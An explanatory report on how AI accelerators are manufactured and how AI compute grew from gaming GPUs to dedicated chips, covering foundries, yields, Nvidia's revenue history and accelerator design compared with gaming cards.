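# Chip fabrication capacity and the growth of AI compute: from gaming chips to dedicated accelerators

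## How is an AI chip made, and who makes it?

AI compute is the calculating capacity of the chips used to train and run AI models. Most of it now comes from AI accelerators, which are chips designed mainly for that purpose. Factories called fabs make chips on discs of silicon, and only a few very expensive fabs can make AI accelerators. A company that makes chips to other companies' designs is called a foundry. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the largest foundry, TSMC of Taiwan, has about 90 percent of the world's capacity for making the most advanced processors.

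For about a decade, some of the growth in AI compute required no new factories. Researchers began with graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations in parallel and which Nvidia first sold for drawing video game images. Later, AI chip designers bought factory capacity that TSMC had built for phone and PC chips. How long such reuse can continue, and what companies must build after it, depends mainly on how many working chips come from each disc of silicon and what else has to go into the package with them.

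### From design file to server

Most designers of AI accelerators own no fabs. Nvidia hires outside suppliers for every phase of manufacturing, from wafers to final testing, according to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026). AMD, its nearest rival in GPUs, also relies on TSMC. Google designs the TPU and Amazon designs Trainium, mainly for their own data centers. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Google partners with Broadcom, and Amazon partners with Marvell and Alchip.

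Nvidia's Rubin GPU is a convenient example because it is new and already sells in quantity. Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that the platform built around it, Vera Rubin, brought in $20 billion in its first quarter. Rubin began as a design file. Engineers call handing the finished file to the foundry "tape-out". Specialists turn the file into a set of masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip. Notebookcheck reported in 2025 that Nvidia had taped out six Rubin-family chips, which TSMC was then testing ahead of trial production. According to Nvidia, volume shipments began about a year later, in the third quarter of 2026.

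Chips are made on a wafer, a polished disc 300 mm across, sliced from an ingot of almost pure silicon. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023) lists the steps as deposition, resist, lithography, etching, ionization and packaging. Machines deposit a thin film on the wafer and coat it with resist, a material that reacts to light. A lithography tool shines light through a patterned mask, and its optics shrink the pattern onto the resist. According to ASML, the Dutch company that makes these tools, the tool then shifts the wafer slightly and prints another copy. Etching removes material wherever the developed resist leaves it exposed, and a beam of ions changes how well selected parts of the silicon conduct electricity.

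These steps make one layer, and a complete chip takes 100 rounds or more, according to Brainport Eindhoven, the development agency of ASML's home region. The finest layers need tools that print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes them (Evertiq, 2025). Older, cheaper tools print the coarser layers. The finished wafer carries dozens of identical processors, called dies, or hundreds if they are small. Technicians test the dies electrically and then cut the wafer apart. The two steps take one to four weeks in Epoch AI's model.

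A processor die is of little use for AI without fast memory beside it. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make this high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking memory dies. Each Nvidia Rubin GPU has two large processor dies and up to 288 gigabytes of HBM, in eight stacks of 12 dies each, for a total of 96 memory dies. Epoch AI estimates that HBM made up about 60 percent of what Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon spent on accelerator components in 2025, compared with about 13 percent for processor dies.

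TSMC joins the parts using a method called CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. Workers place the processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with very dense wiring, and then mount the assembly on a substrate that connects it to a circuit board. Interposers are also made on 300 mm wafers. Notebookcheck put the interposer for Nvidia's Rubin at four times the largest area that a lithography tool can print in one exposure, up from 3.3 times for Blackwell, the previous generation. At that size, little more than a dozen would fit on a wafer. A failed package usually ruins the good processors and memory inside it. Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99 percent of packages succeed with the older form of CoWoS, and somewhat fewer with the form that Nvidia adopted for Blackwell.

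Among the companies with smaller roles, Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics supply substrates, Amkor and SPIL do some of the packaging, and contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Wistron assemble the servers. Rubin is usually sold as a rack the size of a large refrigerator, which holds 72 GPUs and 36 conventional processors. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* that Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month in December 2026. That comes to at least 72,000 GPUs and 576,000 HBM stacks a month, and the stacks contain nearly seven million memory dies.

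Epoch AI estimates that processor dies are fabricated roughly 16 weeks before a finished accelerator ships, and that CoWoS packaging happens roughly 8 weeks before. HBM must be available when packaging starts. Epoch's more recent *Methodology* uses 10 weeks for the processor dies, with a range of 8 to 14, but it counts from the completed wafer, so it excludes time in the fab. These estimates come from public industry sources, and actual times vary with the chip and the customer. By either estimate, a company that wants more accelerators this quarter needed the wafers last quarter, even if the fabs had spare capacity.

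### Nodes, die size and yield

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. TSMC's recent nodes are called N5, N3 and N2. The numbers once referred to a physical dimension in nanometers but are now just labels. A newer node fits more transistors, the switches that do the calculating, into the same area. Nvidia's Blackwell uses a variant of N5, and its Rubin uses a variant of N3. Both GPUs consist of two dies of about the maximum size, but Blackwell has 208 billion transistors and Rubin has 336 billion. N3 wafers also cost more, at $20,000 compared with $17,500 for N5, according to Epoch AI's central estimates. Google and AMD moved to 3-nanometer nodes before Nvidia, with Google's seventh-generation TPU and AMD's MI350 already on them in 2025.

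The optics of a lithography tool limit each exposure to a field of 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm², which sets the maximum size of a die. Nvidia's data center chips have been close to that limit for years. The main die of the A100 generation measured 826 mm², according to Readly (2024). The die of the H100, the GPU used for much of the AI boom of 2023, measures 814 mm², according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Because Nvidia could not make the die much larger, it put two in each package from Blackwell onward and joined them with a very fast link.

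Big dies use silicon badly, for two reasons. Rectangles fit poorly into a circle, and the waste at the rim grows with the size of the rectangle. A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a wafer is

gross dies ≈ π(d/2)² / A − πd / √(2A)

where d is the usable diameter of the wafer and A the area of the die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. If 3 mm at the rim is unusable, as Epoch AI assumes, d is 294 mm.

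The other reason is defects. A speck of dust or a flaw in the pattern can ruin the die it lands on, and a larger die is more likely to be hit. If defects land at random with an average density D, the yield, or share of dies with no defects, is exp(−A × D) for a die of area A. TSMC does not publish defect densities for particular customers' chips, so the table below assumes 0.1 defects per square centimeter. It compares a die of 800 mm², about the size of those in Nvidia's accelerators, with one of 300 mm², about the size of a mid-range gaming GPU.

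| | 800 mm² die | 300 mm² die |
|---|---|---|
| Gross dies per wafer | 61 | 188 |
| Yield | 45% | 74% |
| Good dies per wafer | 27 | 139 |
| Good silicon per wafer | 216 cm² | 417 cm² |

The larger die has 2.7 times the area of the smaller, but a wafer gives only about a fifth as many good large dies, so it produces roughly half as much working silicon by area. This result is sensitive to the assumed defect density. At 0.05 defects per square centimeter, yields rise to 67 percent for the large die and 86 percent for the small one, and the wafer gives about 41 good large dies or 162 good small ones. Real yields are also better than the formula suggests, because designers can switch off a faulty block and sell the rest of the die. Epoch AI uses a range of 50 to 85 percent for advanced nodes, with lower yields for larger dies.

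Each Rubin GPU needs two large dies, so a wafer with 27 good dies supplies enough for 13.5 GPUs on average. Shipping 72,000 GPUs a month would then require about 5,300 wafers a month, not counting packaging losses or the small dies that handle Rubin's input and output.

### Three ways to count AI compute

Forecasts measure AI compute in several units, and the growth rate depends on the unit. The most direct is operations per second, or how many additions and multiplications a chip can do each second. That figure depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. Shorter numbers are less exact but take less work to multiply, and each recent generation of chips has been built to take advantage of shorter ones. Many analysts therefore use H100 equivalents, the number of H100s that would match a given stock of chips. Power companies and data center builders count gigawatts. In *Deep dive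 on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expects the United States to add roughly 20 gigawatts of capacity in 2026, at a rental cost of about $10 billion a year for each gigawatt.

Specifications from Nvidia for three successive products show how the units drift apart. Operations are in quadrillions per second.

| | H100 | Blackwell | Blackwell Ultra |
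|---|---|---|---|
| Large dies per GPU | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Operations with 8-bit numbers | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Operations with 4-bit numbers | none | 10 | 15 |
| Maximum power, watts | 700 | 1,200 | 1,400 |

If a company replaces a million H100s with a million Blackwell Ultras, the chips' power draw doubles from 0.7 to 1.4 gigawatts, excluding cooling and the rest of the building. At 8-bit precision, the new chips are equivalent to 2.5 million H100s. If the company's models run well on 4-bit numbers, the new chips can do 7.5 times as many operations per second as the H100s did at 8 bits. Most of the 8-bit gain comes from doubling the amount of silicon, since each die does only 1.25 times as much 8-bit work as before.

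Comparing chips in H100 equivalents still requires choosing a numerical precision. According to SemiAnalysis, Rubin is about 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell with 4-bit and 8-bit numbers but only about 1.6 times as fast with 16-bit numbers. Speed figures for the same chip can differ even at the same precision. Nvidia advertises up to 50 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second for Rubin, while SemiAnalysis lists 35 quadrillion for ordinary dense calculation, in which the chip skips none of the numbers.

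The number of large dies that fabs must make for a given increase in AI compute depends heavily on the unit of measurement. A fleet of Blackwell Ultras that draws ten times the gigawatts of a fleet of H100s needs ten times as many dies. A fleet with ten times the H100 equivalents, measured at 8 bits, needs eight times as many. A fleet that performs ten times the operations per second needs fewer than three times as many, if it runs at 4 bits and the H100s run at 8.

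## Why did AI research start on gaming chips?

AI research started on gaming chips because they were the cheapest way to do very large numbers of multiplications and additions at once. Drawing a game image and training a neural network both consist largely of that arithmetic, and by the late 2000s gamers were buying suitable chips by the million. Researchers bought graphics cards in shops and put them in desktop computers, so they did not have to pay for a chip design or wait for a factory to make it.

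### The arithmetic that games and neural networks share

A 3D game stores each object as a mesh of points. To show the object from the player's position, the GPU multiplies the coordinates of every point by a matrix, a table of numbers that describes where the camera is and which way it faces. With the usual 4-by-4 matrix, each point takes 16 multiplications and 12 additions. The GPU then calculates the color of each pixel by adding up the effects of lights and surface textures, each multiplied by a weight. A 1,920-by-1,080-pixel screen redrawn 60 times a second requires about 124 million of these color calculations per second.

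A graphics chip can compute almost any pixel without first computing its neighbors. Programmers call such work "embarrassingly parallel". Stratechery's *Nvidia In the Valley* explains that every additional core therefore raises performance, so a graphics chip can consist of thousands of simple cores.

Neural networks have the same structure. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function f:

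y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is a constant, and training adjusts the weights and b. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 neurons needs about 16.8 million multiplications for each example, and the sums for all the neurons can be computed at the same time. Training adds further matrix multiplications to calculate how each weight should change, and repeats the whole process over millions of examples.

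An ordinary processor, or CPU, is poorly suited to graphics and machine learning. It devotes much of its silicon to caches and control circuits, which help it run one complicated sequence of instructions quickly. A GPU devotes more of its silicon to arithmetic. It also has faster memory, which both kinds of work need. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang about Manufacturing Intelligence*, Huang said that graphics uses more memory bandwidth than almost anything else, because the chip paints over the same pixels repeatedly and must check each time which object is in front. Machine learning needs the bandwidth to move training data through the chip.

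### CUDA and who paid for it

The first graphics chips could carry out only a fixed list of drawing steps. Nvidia later made the steps programmable, using small programs called shaders, so that game artists could create their own effects. Scientists noticed that shaders could do other calculations too, but they had to format their data as images to use them. CUDA, which Nvidia announced in 2006 and released the following year, let programmers use a GPU from a version of the programming language C without knowing how to program graphics.

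Nvidia put CUDA into everything it made, including its GeForce gaming cards, instead of limiting it to expensive professional cards, because software developers want a large installed base, Huang told Stratechery. It also kept each generation compatible with the last. A student with a gaming PC therefore already owned hardware that could run CUDA. It also helped that Nvidia had earlier given the GeForce FX the same 32-bit format as CPUs, though Microsoft's graphics standard specified 24-bit arithmetic, so that a scientific program would give the same answer on either chip.

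Huang recalled that the programmable shaders took up transistors that the games of the time did not use, which made the chips expensive and put pressure on Nvidia's profit margins. Sales to gamers covered that cost for years. According to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2017 Results*, the company's operating expenses in fiscal 2016, which include research and development, were $2.06 billion. Its data center revenue that year was $339 million, too little to pay for the company's engineering even four years after neural networks had begun to win competitions on its chips.

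### The first networks trained on gaming cards

*Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) made an early and detailed case for training on GPUs. The Stanford researchers trained deep belief networks, an early kind of multilayer network that learns patterns from unlabeled data. They compared a GeForce GTX 280, a gaming card with 240 cores and 1 gigabyte of memory, with a dual-core CPU in the same computer.

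On the main test, the GPU was 12 to 72 times as fast as the CPU, and its advantage was greatest for the largest networks. With a network of 45 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), the GPU processed a million examples in about 29 minutes, while the CPU needed more than a day. The GPU also cut the time needed to train a four-layer network with 100 million parameters from several weeks to about one day. At the time, most published networks of this type had fewer than 4 million parameters.

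These gains required new software. Copying data between the computer's main memory and the card could take longer than the arithmetic, so Raina and colleagues kept all the parameters on the card and sent over training examples in large batches. The speedup was smaller when the work involved many small matrices. On a network that processed an image in overlapping patches, the GPU was only about 10 times as fast. For sparse coding, another learning method, it was 5 to 15 times as fast as earlier methods.

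Other researchers were moving image-recognition networks onto graphics cards at about the same time. Nvidia says AI researchers around the world were using its GPUs by 2010. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a network now called AlexNet in the ImageNet competition, and its result persuaded the rest of the field. Entrants had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on 1.2 million labeled examples.

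AlexNet had about 60 million parameters in eight layers. Krizhevsky trained it on two GeForce GTX 580s, gaming cards that had gone on sale in 2010 for about $500. He used the version with 3 gigabytes of memory, but the network still did not fit on one card, so he put half on each and let the halves exchange data only at certain layers. Training took five to six days. The competition counted an answer as wrong if the correct category was not among a program's top five guesses. AlexNet was wrong on 15.3 percent of the test images, and the next best entry was wrong on 26.2 percent.

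The Toronto team reported that the network's size was limited mainly by the memory on GPUs at the time and by how long they were willing to spend on training. They expected to get better results just by waiting for larger datasets and faster GPUs, whose development gamers were already funding.

Researchers soon combined more cards. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (COTS means "commodity off-the-shelf") described two ways to get more computing power for deep learning, both of which large AI data centers now use. One was to connect many ordinary machines in a cluster, and the other was to use GPUs so that each machine could do more arithmetic.

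### Cards, designs and factories

The common claim that AI grew by repurposing gaming chips can mean that AI developers bought the same cards as gamers, that Nvidia sold the same chip design to both groups, or that factories switched capacity built for gaming chips to AI chips. Only the last is reallocation, and it matters most for how far AI compute can grow. The three happened in different years.

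AI researchers commonly bought gaming cards from about 2009 until the mid-2010s, and small laboratories and hobbyists still do. Large companies moved to server products as their clusters grew. Nvidia encouraged this move in late 2017 by changing the license for the GeForce driver, the software a card needs to run, to prohibit use in data centers except for blockchain processing. Nvidia argued that it had not designed the cards to run day and night in crowded racks, and said it did not intend to stop smaller-scale research. It also had a commercial reason, since its top gaming card at the time, the GTX 1080 Ti, cost $699, while its data center cards cost several thousand dollars.

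Until about 2016, Nvidia's data center GPUs were largely gaming chips on different boards. Nvidia was already selling its Tesla GPUs for high-performance computing in fiscal 2011, and one of them, the Tesla M2090, used the same die as the GTX 580 gaming card. In 2016 Nvidia released the P100, whose large die it never sold on a gaming card, and its leading data center GPUs have had their own designs ever since. Some cheaper server cards still share a die with gaming cards. The L40, for example, uses the die of the RTX 4090, the top gaming card of 2022.

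The manufacturing record is less tidy. The table shows which foundry and process Nvidia used for leading products in each generation.

| Year | Data center GPU | Gaming GPU | Same die? | Same process? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | M2090, TSMC 40 nm | GTX 580, TSMC 40 nm | Yes | Yes |
| 2015 | M40, TSMC 28 nm | GTX Titan X, TSMC 28 nm | Yes | Yes |
| 2016–17 | P100, TSMC 16 nm | GTX 1080 Ti, TSMC 16 nm | No | Yes |
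| 2017–18 | V100, TSMC 12 nm | RTX 2080 Ti, TSMC 12 nm | No | Yes |
| 2020 | A100, TSMC 7 nm | RTX 3090, Samsung 8 nm | No | No |
| 2022 | H100, TSMC N5 family | RTX 4090, TSMC N5 family | No | Yes |
| 2025 | Blackwell, TSMC N5 family | RTX 5090, TSMC N5 family | No | Nearly |

In 2020 Samsung made Nvidia's RTX 30 series gaming chips in South Korea, and TSMC made Nvidia's A100 data center chip in Taiwan. Nvidia could not have canceled RTX 3090s and used the freed capacity to make A100s. A chip design has to follow the rules of one manufacturing process, so engineers would have had to redo much of the A100 to make it at Samsung. The chips that trained the large language models of 2021 and 2022 therefore did not come from gaming factories that had switched to AI.

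In 2022, both product lines returned to a single TSMC process, which Nvidia calls 4N, with the H100 and the RTX 4090. Nvidia could then, in principle, make more of one product by making less of the other. Stratechery puts the die area at about 608 mm² for the RTX 4090 and 814 mm² for the H100. With the same formulas and defect density as before, a wafer yields about 46 good RTX 4090 dies or 27 good H100 dies. Nvidia had a strong incentive to choose the H100, because the RTX 4090 launched at $1,599, while press reports commonly put the price of an H100 at $25,000 or more.

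Wafers can be shifted from gaming chips to H100s because both use the same process, but extra wafers alone do not produce more H100s. Each H100 also needs HBM and CoWoS packaging, which gaming cards do not use, and in 2023 TSMC's chairman blamed a shortage of CoWoS capacity for the limited supply of AI chips. Nvidia's newest data center chip, Rubin, uses N3, while the RTX 50 gaming cards use the N5 family, so the two no longer share a process.

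### Cryptocurrency miners as rival buyers

Miners of the cryptocurrency Ether wanted gaming cards for much the same reason as AI researchers. Until 2022 the Ethereum network relied on "proof of work", in which miners compete for a reward by having their computers guess numbers until one passes a mathematical test. The guesses are independent, so a card's thousands of cores can work on them at once. Ethereum's test also required constantly reading from memory, which suited graphics cards and made custom chips less attractive. Bitcoin miners, by contrast, had almost all switched to custom chips.

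In 2017 the price of Ether rose steeply, and miners bought so many cards that gamers and small AI laboratories faced shortages and high prices. When Ether's price collapsed in 2018, Nvidia was left with unsold stock, and its gaming revenue in the quarter to January 2019 was 45 percent lower than a year earlier. A year later, quarterly gaming revenue had recovered by more than $500 million, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Releases Q4 FY2020 Earnings*, but total revenue for fiscal 2020 fell by 7 percent.

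The next mining boom began in 2020, during a pandemic rush for gaming hardware. In 2021 Nvidia began limiting how fast new GeForce cards could mine Ether and sold separate mining processors. In September 2022 Ethereum abandoned proof of work, and according to Stratechery, mining operations built on thousands of Nvidia GPUs became worthless overnight. Used cards flooded the market just as the extra chips Nvidia had ordered during the pandemic were arriving. The company cut prices and delayed its next generation of gaming cards to clear the stock. In the quarter ending in January 2023, Nvidia reported gaming revenue of $1.83 billion, down 46 percent from a year earlier.

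This second boom took few chips from the largest AI developers, and the bust freed no capacity to make A100s, because Samsung made the chips for the RTX 30 cards that miners wanted and TSMC made the A100. Some miners did move into AI, but they brought buildings, power connections and experience with GPUs rather than useful chips. CoreWeave began as an Ether mining company and is now a large cloud provider. It was one of five cloud providers receiving Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks in November 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

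### From gaming company to data center company

Nvidia's accounts show when AI stopped depending on gamers' money. The company's total revenue was about $4.3 billion in fiscal 2013, the year of AlexNet, but it published separate figures for gaming and data centers only from fiscal 2015. Its fiscal years end in late January, so fiscal 2023 is mostly calendar 2022. The table gives revenue in billions of dollars, taken from the company's reports, including *Segment Information*, a note to its accounts for fiscal 2026.

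| Fiscal year | Gaming | Data center | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 5.0 |
| 2017 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 6.9 |
| 2018 | 5.5 | 1.9 | 9.7 |
| 2019 | 6.2 | 2.9 | 11.7 |
| 2020 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 10.9 |
| 2021 | 7.8 | 6.7 | 16.7 |
| 2022 | 12.5 | 10.6 | 26.9 |
| 2023 | 9.1 | 15.0 | 27.0 |
| 2024 | 10.4 | 47.5 | 60.9 |
| 2025 | 11.4 | 115.2 | 130.5 |
| 2026 | 16.0 | 193.7 | 215.9 |

Deep learning was already driving Nvidia's data center sales by 2017, when they reached $409 million in a quarter (Feldman, 2017, *NVIDIA Reports Strong First Quarter on Record Datacenter Revenue*). Data center revenue first passed gaming revenue in a quarter in mid-2020, soon after Nvidia bought the networking company Mellanox. Gaming then moved ahead again, and fiscal 2023 was the first full year in which data centers brought in more. The mining bust widened the gap that year, but data center revenue of $15.0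 billion would have exceeded gaming's record $12.5 billion from the year before.

The gaming column includes an unknown amount of revenue from chips bought for cryptocurrency mining. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined Nvidia $5.5 million for failing to tell investors that mining had been a significant part of its gaming growth in fiscal 2018. The data center column includes networking equipment, which accounted for $31.4 billion of the fiscal 2026 total.

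Nvidia no longer reports gaming revenue separately. The last figure was $3.7 billion, for the quarter to January 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia posts record $215 billion annual revenue in latest quarterly earnings report*. Data centers brought in $62.3 billion that quarter, or 91.5 percent of sales, according to S&P Global's *Nvidia post earnings review* (2026). Nvidia has since combined gaming with workstations, cars and other devices under the name "Edge Computing", according to Our World in Data's *NVIDIA's quarterly revenue by market segment* (2026). That whole group brought in $8.2 billion in the quarter to October 2026. Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the same quarter, more than 300 times as much as in all of fiscal 2016.

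Nvidia's gaming revenue also grew almost sixfold between fiscal 2016 and fiscal 2026, so the company did not build its AI business by shrinking its gaming business. Revenue understates how much silicon gaming uses, because a wafer of gaming dies sells for far less than a wafer of AI dies. Still, most of the manufacturing capacity behind the growth in AI chips must have come from outside gaming.

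## How do dedicated AI accelerators differ from gaming chips?

A dedicated AI accelerator devotes most of its silicon to multiplying matrices of low-precision numbers. Its memory sits in the same package and is several times faster than a gaming card's, and fast links let many accelerators work on one model. Gaming chips have some of the same circuits, but they also have hardware for drawing images and use cheaper memory. Google and Nvidia introduced these differences one at a time, starting in about 2015.

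### Google's first TPU

Google began discussing special chips in 2006, but its ordinary servers had so much spare capacity that extra computing was almost free. In 2013 it projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, speech recognition would force it to double its data centers. It then bought GPUs for training and designed its own chip for inference (running a trained model). This chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), took 15 months from design to deployment and entered service in 2015. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the chip and measures its performance.

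Its main part is a grid of 256 by 256 units, each of which multiplies two 8-bit integers and adds the product to a sum. At 700 million cycles a second, and counting the multiplication and the addition separately, the peak speed is

256 × 256 × 2 × 700 million ≈ 92 trillion operations per second

The weights stay in place while the inputs move across the grid and the sums pass from unit to unit. Each input is read from on-chip memory once and used in 256 multiplications. This saves energy, because reading a large memory uses much more power than arithmetic. Control circuits fill only 2 percent of the die.

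Google compared the TPU with an Intel server CPU and one die of Nvidia's K80 GPU, using six programs that represented 95 percent of its inference work. With the programs weighted by actual use, the TPU was 29 times as fast as the CPU and 15 times as fast as the GPU die. It did 41 to 83 times as much work per watt as the CPU and 25 to 29 times as much as the GPU, not counting the host server's power.

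The K80 was a fairly weak basis for comparison. Its design was several years old, it had no faster mode for numbers with fewer bits, and Google ran it with its higher-speed "boost" setting turned off. On one program, it reached only 37 percent of its maximum throughput when it had to respond within 7 milliseconds. But the TPU's lead did not come from a newer manufacturing process, since both chips used a 28-nanometer one, and the TPU's die was much smaller.

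The TPU's weakness was its memory. It used ordinary DDR3 chips that supplied 34 gigabytes a second, about a fifth of the K80's rate. A program's speed cannot exceed

min(peak speed, 2 × I × B)

where B is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second and I is the number of multiplications the program does with each byte of weights it reads. One of Google's programs had an I of 200, which gives a limit of 13.6 trillion operations per second. It reached 12.3 trillion, or 13 percent of the chip's peak. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that the K80's graphics memory would have roughly tripled the TPU's average speed.

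### HBM, matrix units and shorter numbers

Nvidia's P100, released in 2016, was its first GPU with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Google added HBM to its second TPU the following year, when it began using TPUs for training as well. HBM moves data faster because it has many more wires to the processor. Circuit boards cannot carry wires that dense, so HBM requires an interposer. Patel calculates that a stack of the HBM4 used in Rubin, with 2,048 data connections, moves about 2.5 terabytes a second across 11 to 13 mm of the processor's edge. Ordinary DDR5 memory would supply 64 to 128 gigabytes a second across the same width. Edge space is scarce because lithography limits the size of a die, and the die also needs room for its links to other chips.

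The V100, released in 2017, introduced tensor cores, Nvidia's version of the matrix unit. An ordinary GPU core spends most of its energy fetching instructions and numbers. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024), by Nvidia's chief scientist, puts this overhead at 20 times the energy of the arithmetic for a single 16-bit multiply-and-add. A tensor core multiplies two small matrices with one instruction, which cuts the overhead to 22 percent of the energy of the arithmetic. Nvidia also kept the ordinary cores, so its chips remained more flexible than Google's.

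Numbers with fewer bits require less chip area and memory traffic. According to Jouppi and colleagues, an 8-bit integer multiplication can take a sixth of the energy and area of a 16-bit floating-point one. The H100 added support for 8-bit floating-point numbers, which are useful for training because they cover a wider range of values than 8-bit integers. Blackwell added support for 4-bit numbers.

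A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Dally warned that simply switching from 8 bits to 4 makes accuracy "drop precipitously", The Next Platform reported. To limit the loss, Nvidia gives each block of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor. Each number then takes 4 + 8/16 = 4.5 bits, so a model needs about 56 percent of the memory it would need at 8 bits. Nvidia says accuracy is often less than 1 percent lower than with 8-bit numbers.

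Nvidia also removed most of the graphics circuits from its data center chips. In the H100, only two of the 66 processor clusters can still run the programs that draw images, according to Nvidia (2022). Nvidia does not publish how much chip area this saved.

### Links between chips and dies

Large models do not fit on one chip. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has served its model to users from groups of 160 GPUs, according to Patel. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second within a chip, about one terabyte a second between chips in a rack, and about 100 gigabytes a second between racks. Processors therefore wait longer for data from another chip, and longer still for data from another rack.

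Nvidia connects its GPUs with NVLink, which carries 900 gigabytes a second to and from each H100 and 1,800 to and from each Blackwell GPU. With Blackwell, Nvidia also extended NVLink from servers of eight GPUs to racks of 72. Each Blackwell package contains two dies, joined by a 10-terabyte-a-second connection that lets software treat them as one GPU.

These changes can matter more than arithmetic speed. Patel says Blackwell performs about 20 times better than the H100's generation on models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI when each user receives 100 tokens, or word fragments, a second. Yet it performs only two or three times as many operations per second, and both generations use the same process family. Serving users that fast suits the newer system, so the 20-fold figure is a poor guide to the average gain.

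Google's seventh-generation TPU and Amazon's Trainium 3 have similar components. Google lists its chip at 4.6 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, with 192 gigabytes of HBM and links for up to 9,216 chips. Amazon lists Trainium 3 at 2.5 quadrillion operations per second, with 144 gigabytes of HBM and up to 144 chips in one system. The Computer History Museum's *The Silicon Gold Rush* (2026) describes a public discussion in which Dally and Google's Norm Jouppi agreed that AI work pushes designers toward matrix units, high memory bandwidth and fast links. Dally said that the chips still differ in number formats and networking.

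### A gaming card beside an accelerator

The RTX 5090 and the B200 both belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Nvidia (2025) describes the gaming version as the "same architecture", optimized for graphics that use neural networks. The table's specifications for the RTX 5090 come from Nvidia, and those for the B200 come from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200*. The B200's die area is an estimate from AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced*.

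| | RTX 5090 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | One of 750 mm² | Two of just over 800 mm² |
| Memory | 32 GB of GDDR7 | 180 GB of HBM3e |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 1.8 | 8 |
| 4-bit operations per second, quadrillions | 1.7 | 9 |
| Link to other GPUs, gigabytes per second | 128 | 1,800 |
| Maximum power, watts | 575 | 1,000 |
| Price | $1,999 | About $30,000–40,000 |

The gaming chip's price is the launch price reported by The FPS Review. Nvidia doesn't publish a price for the B200, and the range is what Huang told CNBC in 2024 a Blackwell GPU would cost. Nvidia's racks use a 1,200-watt version of the accelerator that is about 11 percent faster.

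The B200 has a little over twice the silicon of the RTX 5090 but does 5.4 times as many 4-bit operations per second, or about 2.5 times as many per square millimeter. Both chips use variants of the same TSMC process, so almost all of that difference comes from design. The gap is wider at 16 bits because the RTX 5090 runs at half speed when it adds up 16-bit products in the more exact 32-bit format, as training usually requires. By Lockwood's figures, the B200 is then nearly 11 times as fast.

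Even with HBM, the B200 accelerator has less memory bandwidth relative to its arithmetic than the RTX 5090 gaming card. At 4 bits, the B200 can do about 1,100 operations for each byte it reads from memory, and the RTX 5090 about 900. The B200 needs HBM just to keep its additional matrix units about as busy as the gaming card's.

### Separating design from process

Nvidia usually advertises each chip's speed at the shortest number format the chip supports, so advertised speeds combine several kinds of progress. The next table compares chips at 16-bit precision without sparsity, a feature that skips some zeros. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second, and the last column divides speed by the number of transistors.

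| GPU | TSMC process | Transistors, billions | 16-bit speed | Operations per second per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 16 nm | 15.3 | 21 | 1,400 |
| V100 | 12 nm | 21.1 | 125 | 5,900 |
| A100 | 7 nm | 54.2 | 312 | 5,800 |
| H100 | N5 family | 80 | 1,000 | 12,500 |
| Blackwell | N5 family | 208 | 2,500 | 12,000 |
| Rubin | N3 family | 336 | 4,000 | 11,900 |

The V100 was six times as fast as the P100, mostly because of its tensor cores and partly because its die was a third larger. Almost all of the gain came from design, since transistor density barely changed, at about 25 million per square millimeter based on Wccftech's figures for transistors and die area.

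The A100's speed gain over its predecessor came almost entirely from a better manufacturing process. The die stayed about the same size, but the 7-nanometer process fit 2.6 times as many transistors on it, and 16-bit arithmetic ran 2.5 times as fast.

The H100 improved on the A100 through both chip design and a new manufacturing process. Nvidia attributes the gain to 22 percent more processor cores, twice as much work per core in each clock cycle, and a clock about 1.3 times as fast. Multiplied together, these make the H100 3.2 times as fast as the A100 with 16-bit numbers. Using 8-bit numbers doubles that to about six times. The new process made room for the extra cores and allowed the faster clock, but maximum power also rose from 400 to 700 watts.

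Blackwell's 16-bit gain, like its 8-bit gain, came mainly from using two dies. Tom's Hardware linked the small gain per die to density not improving much. Rubin also has two dies, and with the move to N3, its 16-bit speed and transistor count are both 1.6 times Blackwell's.

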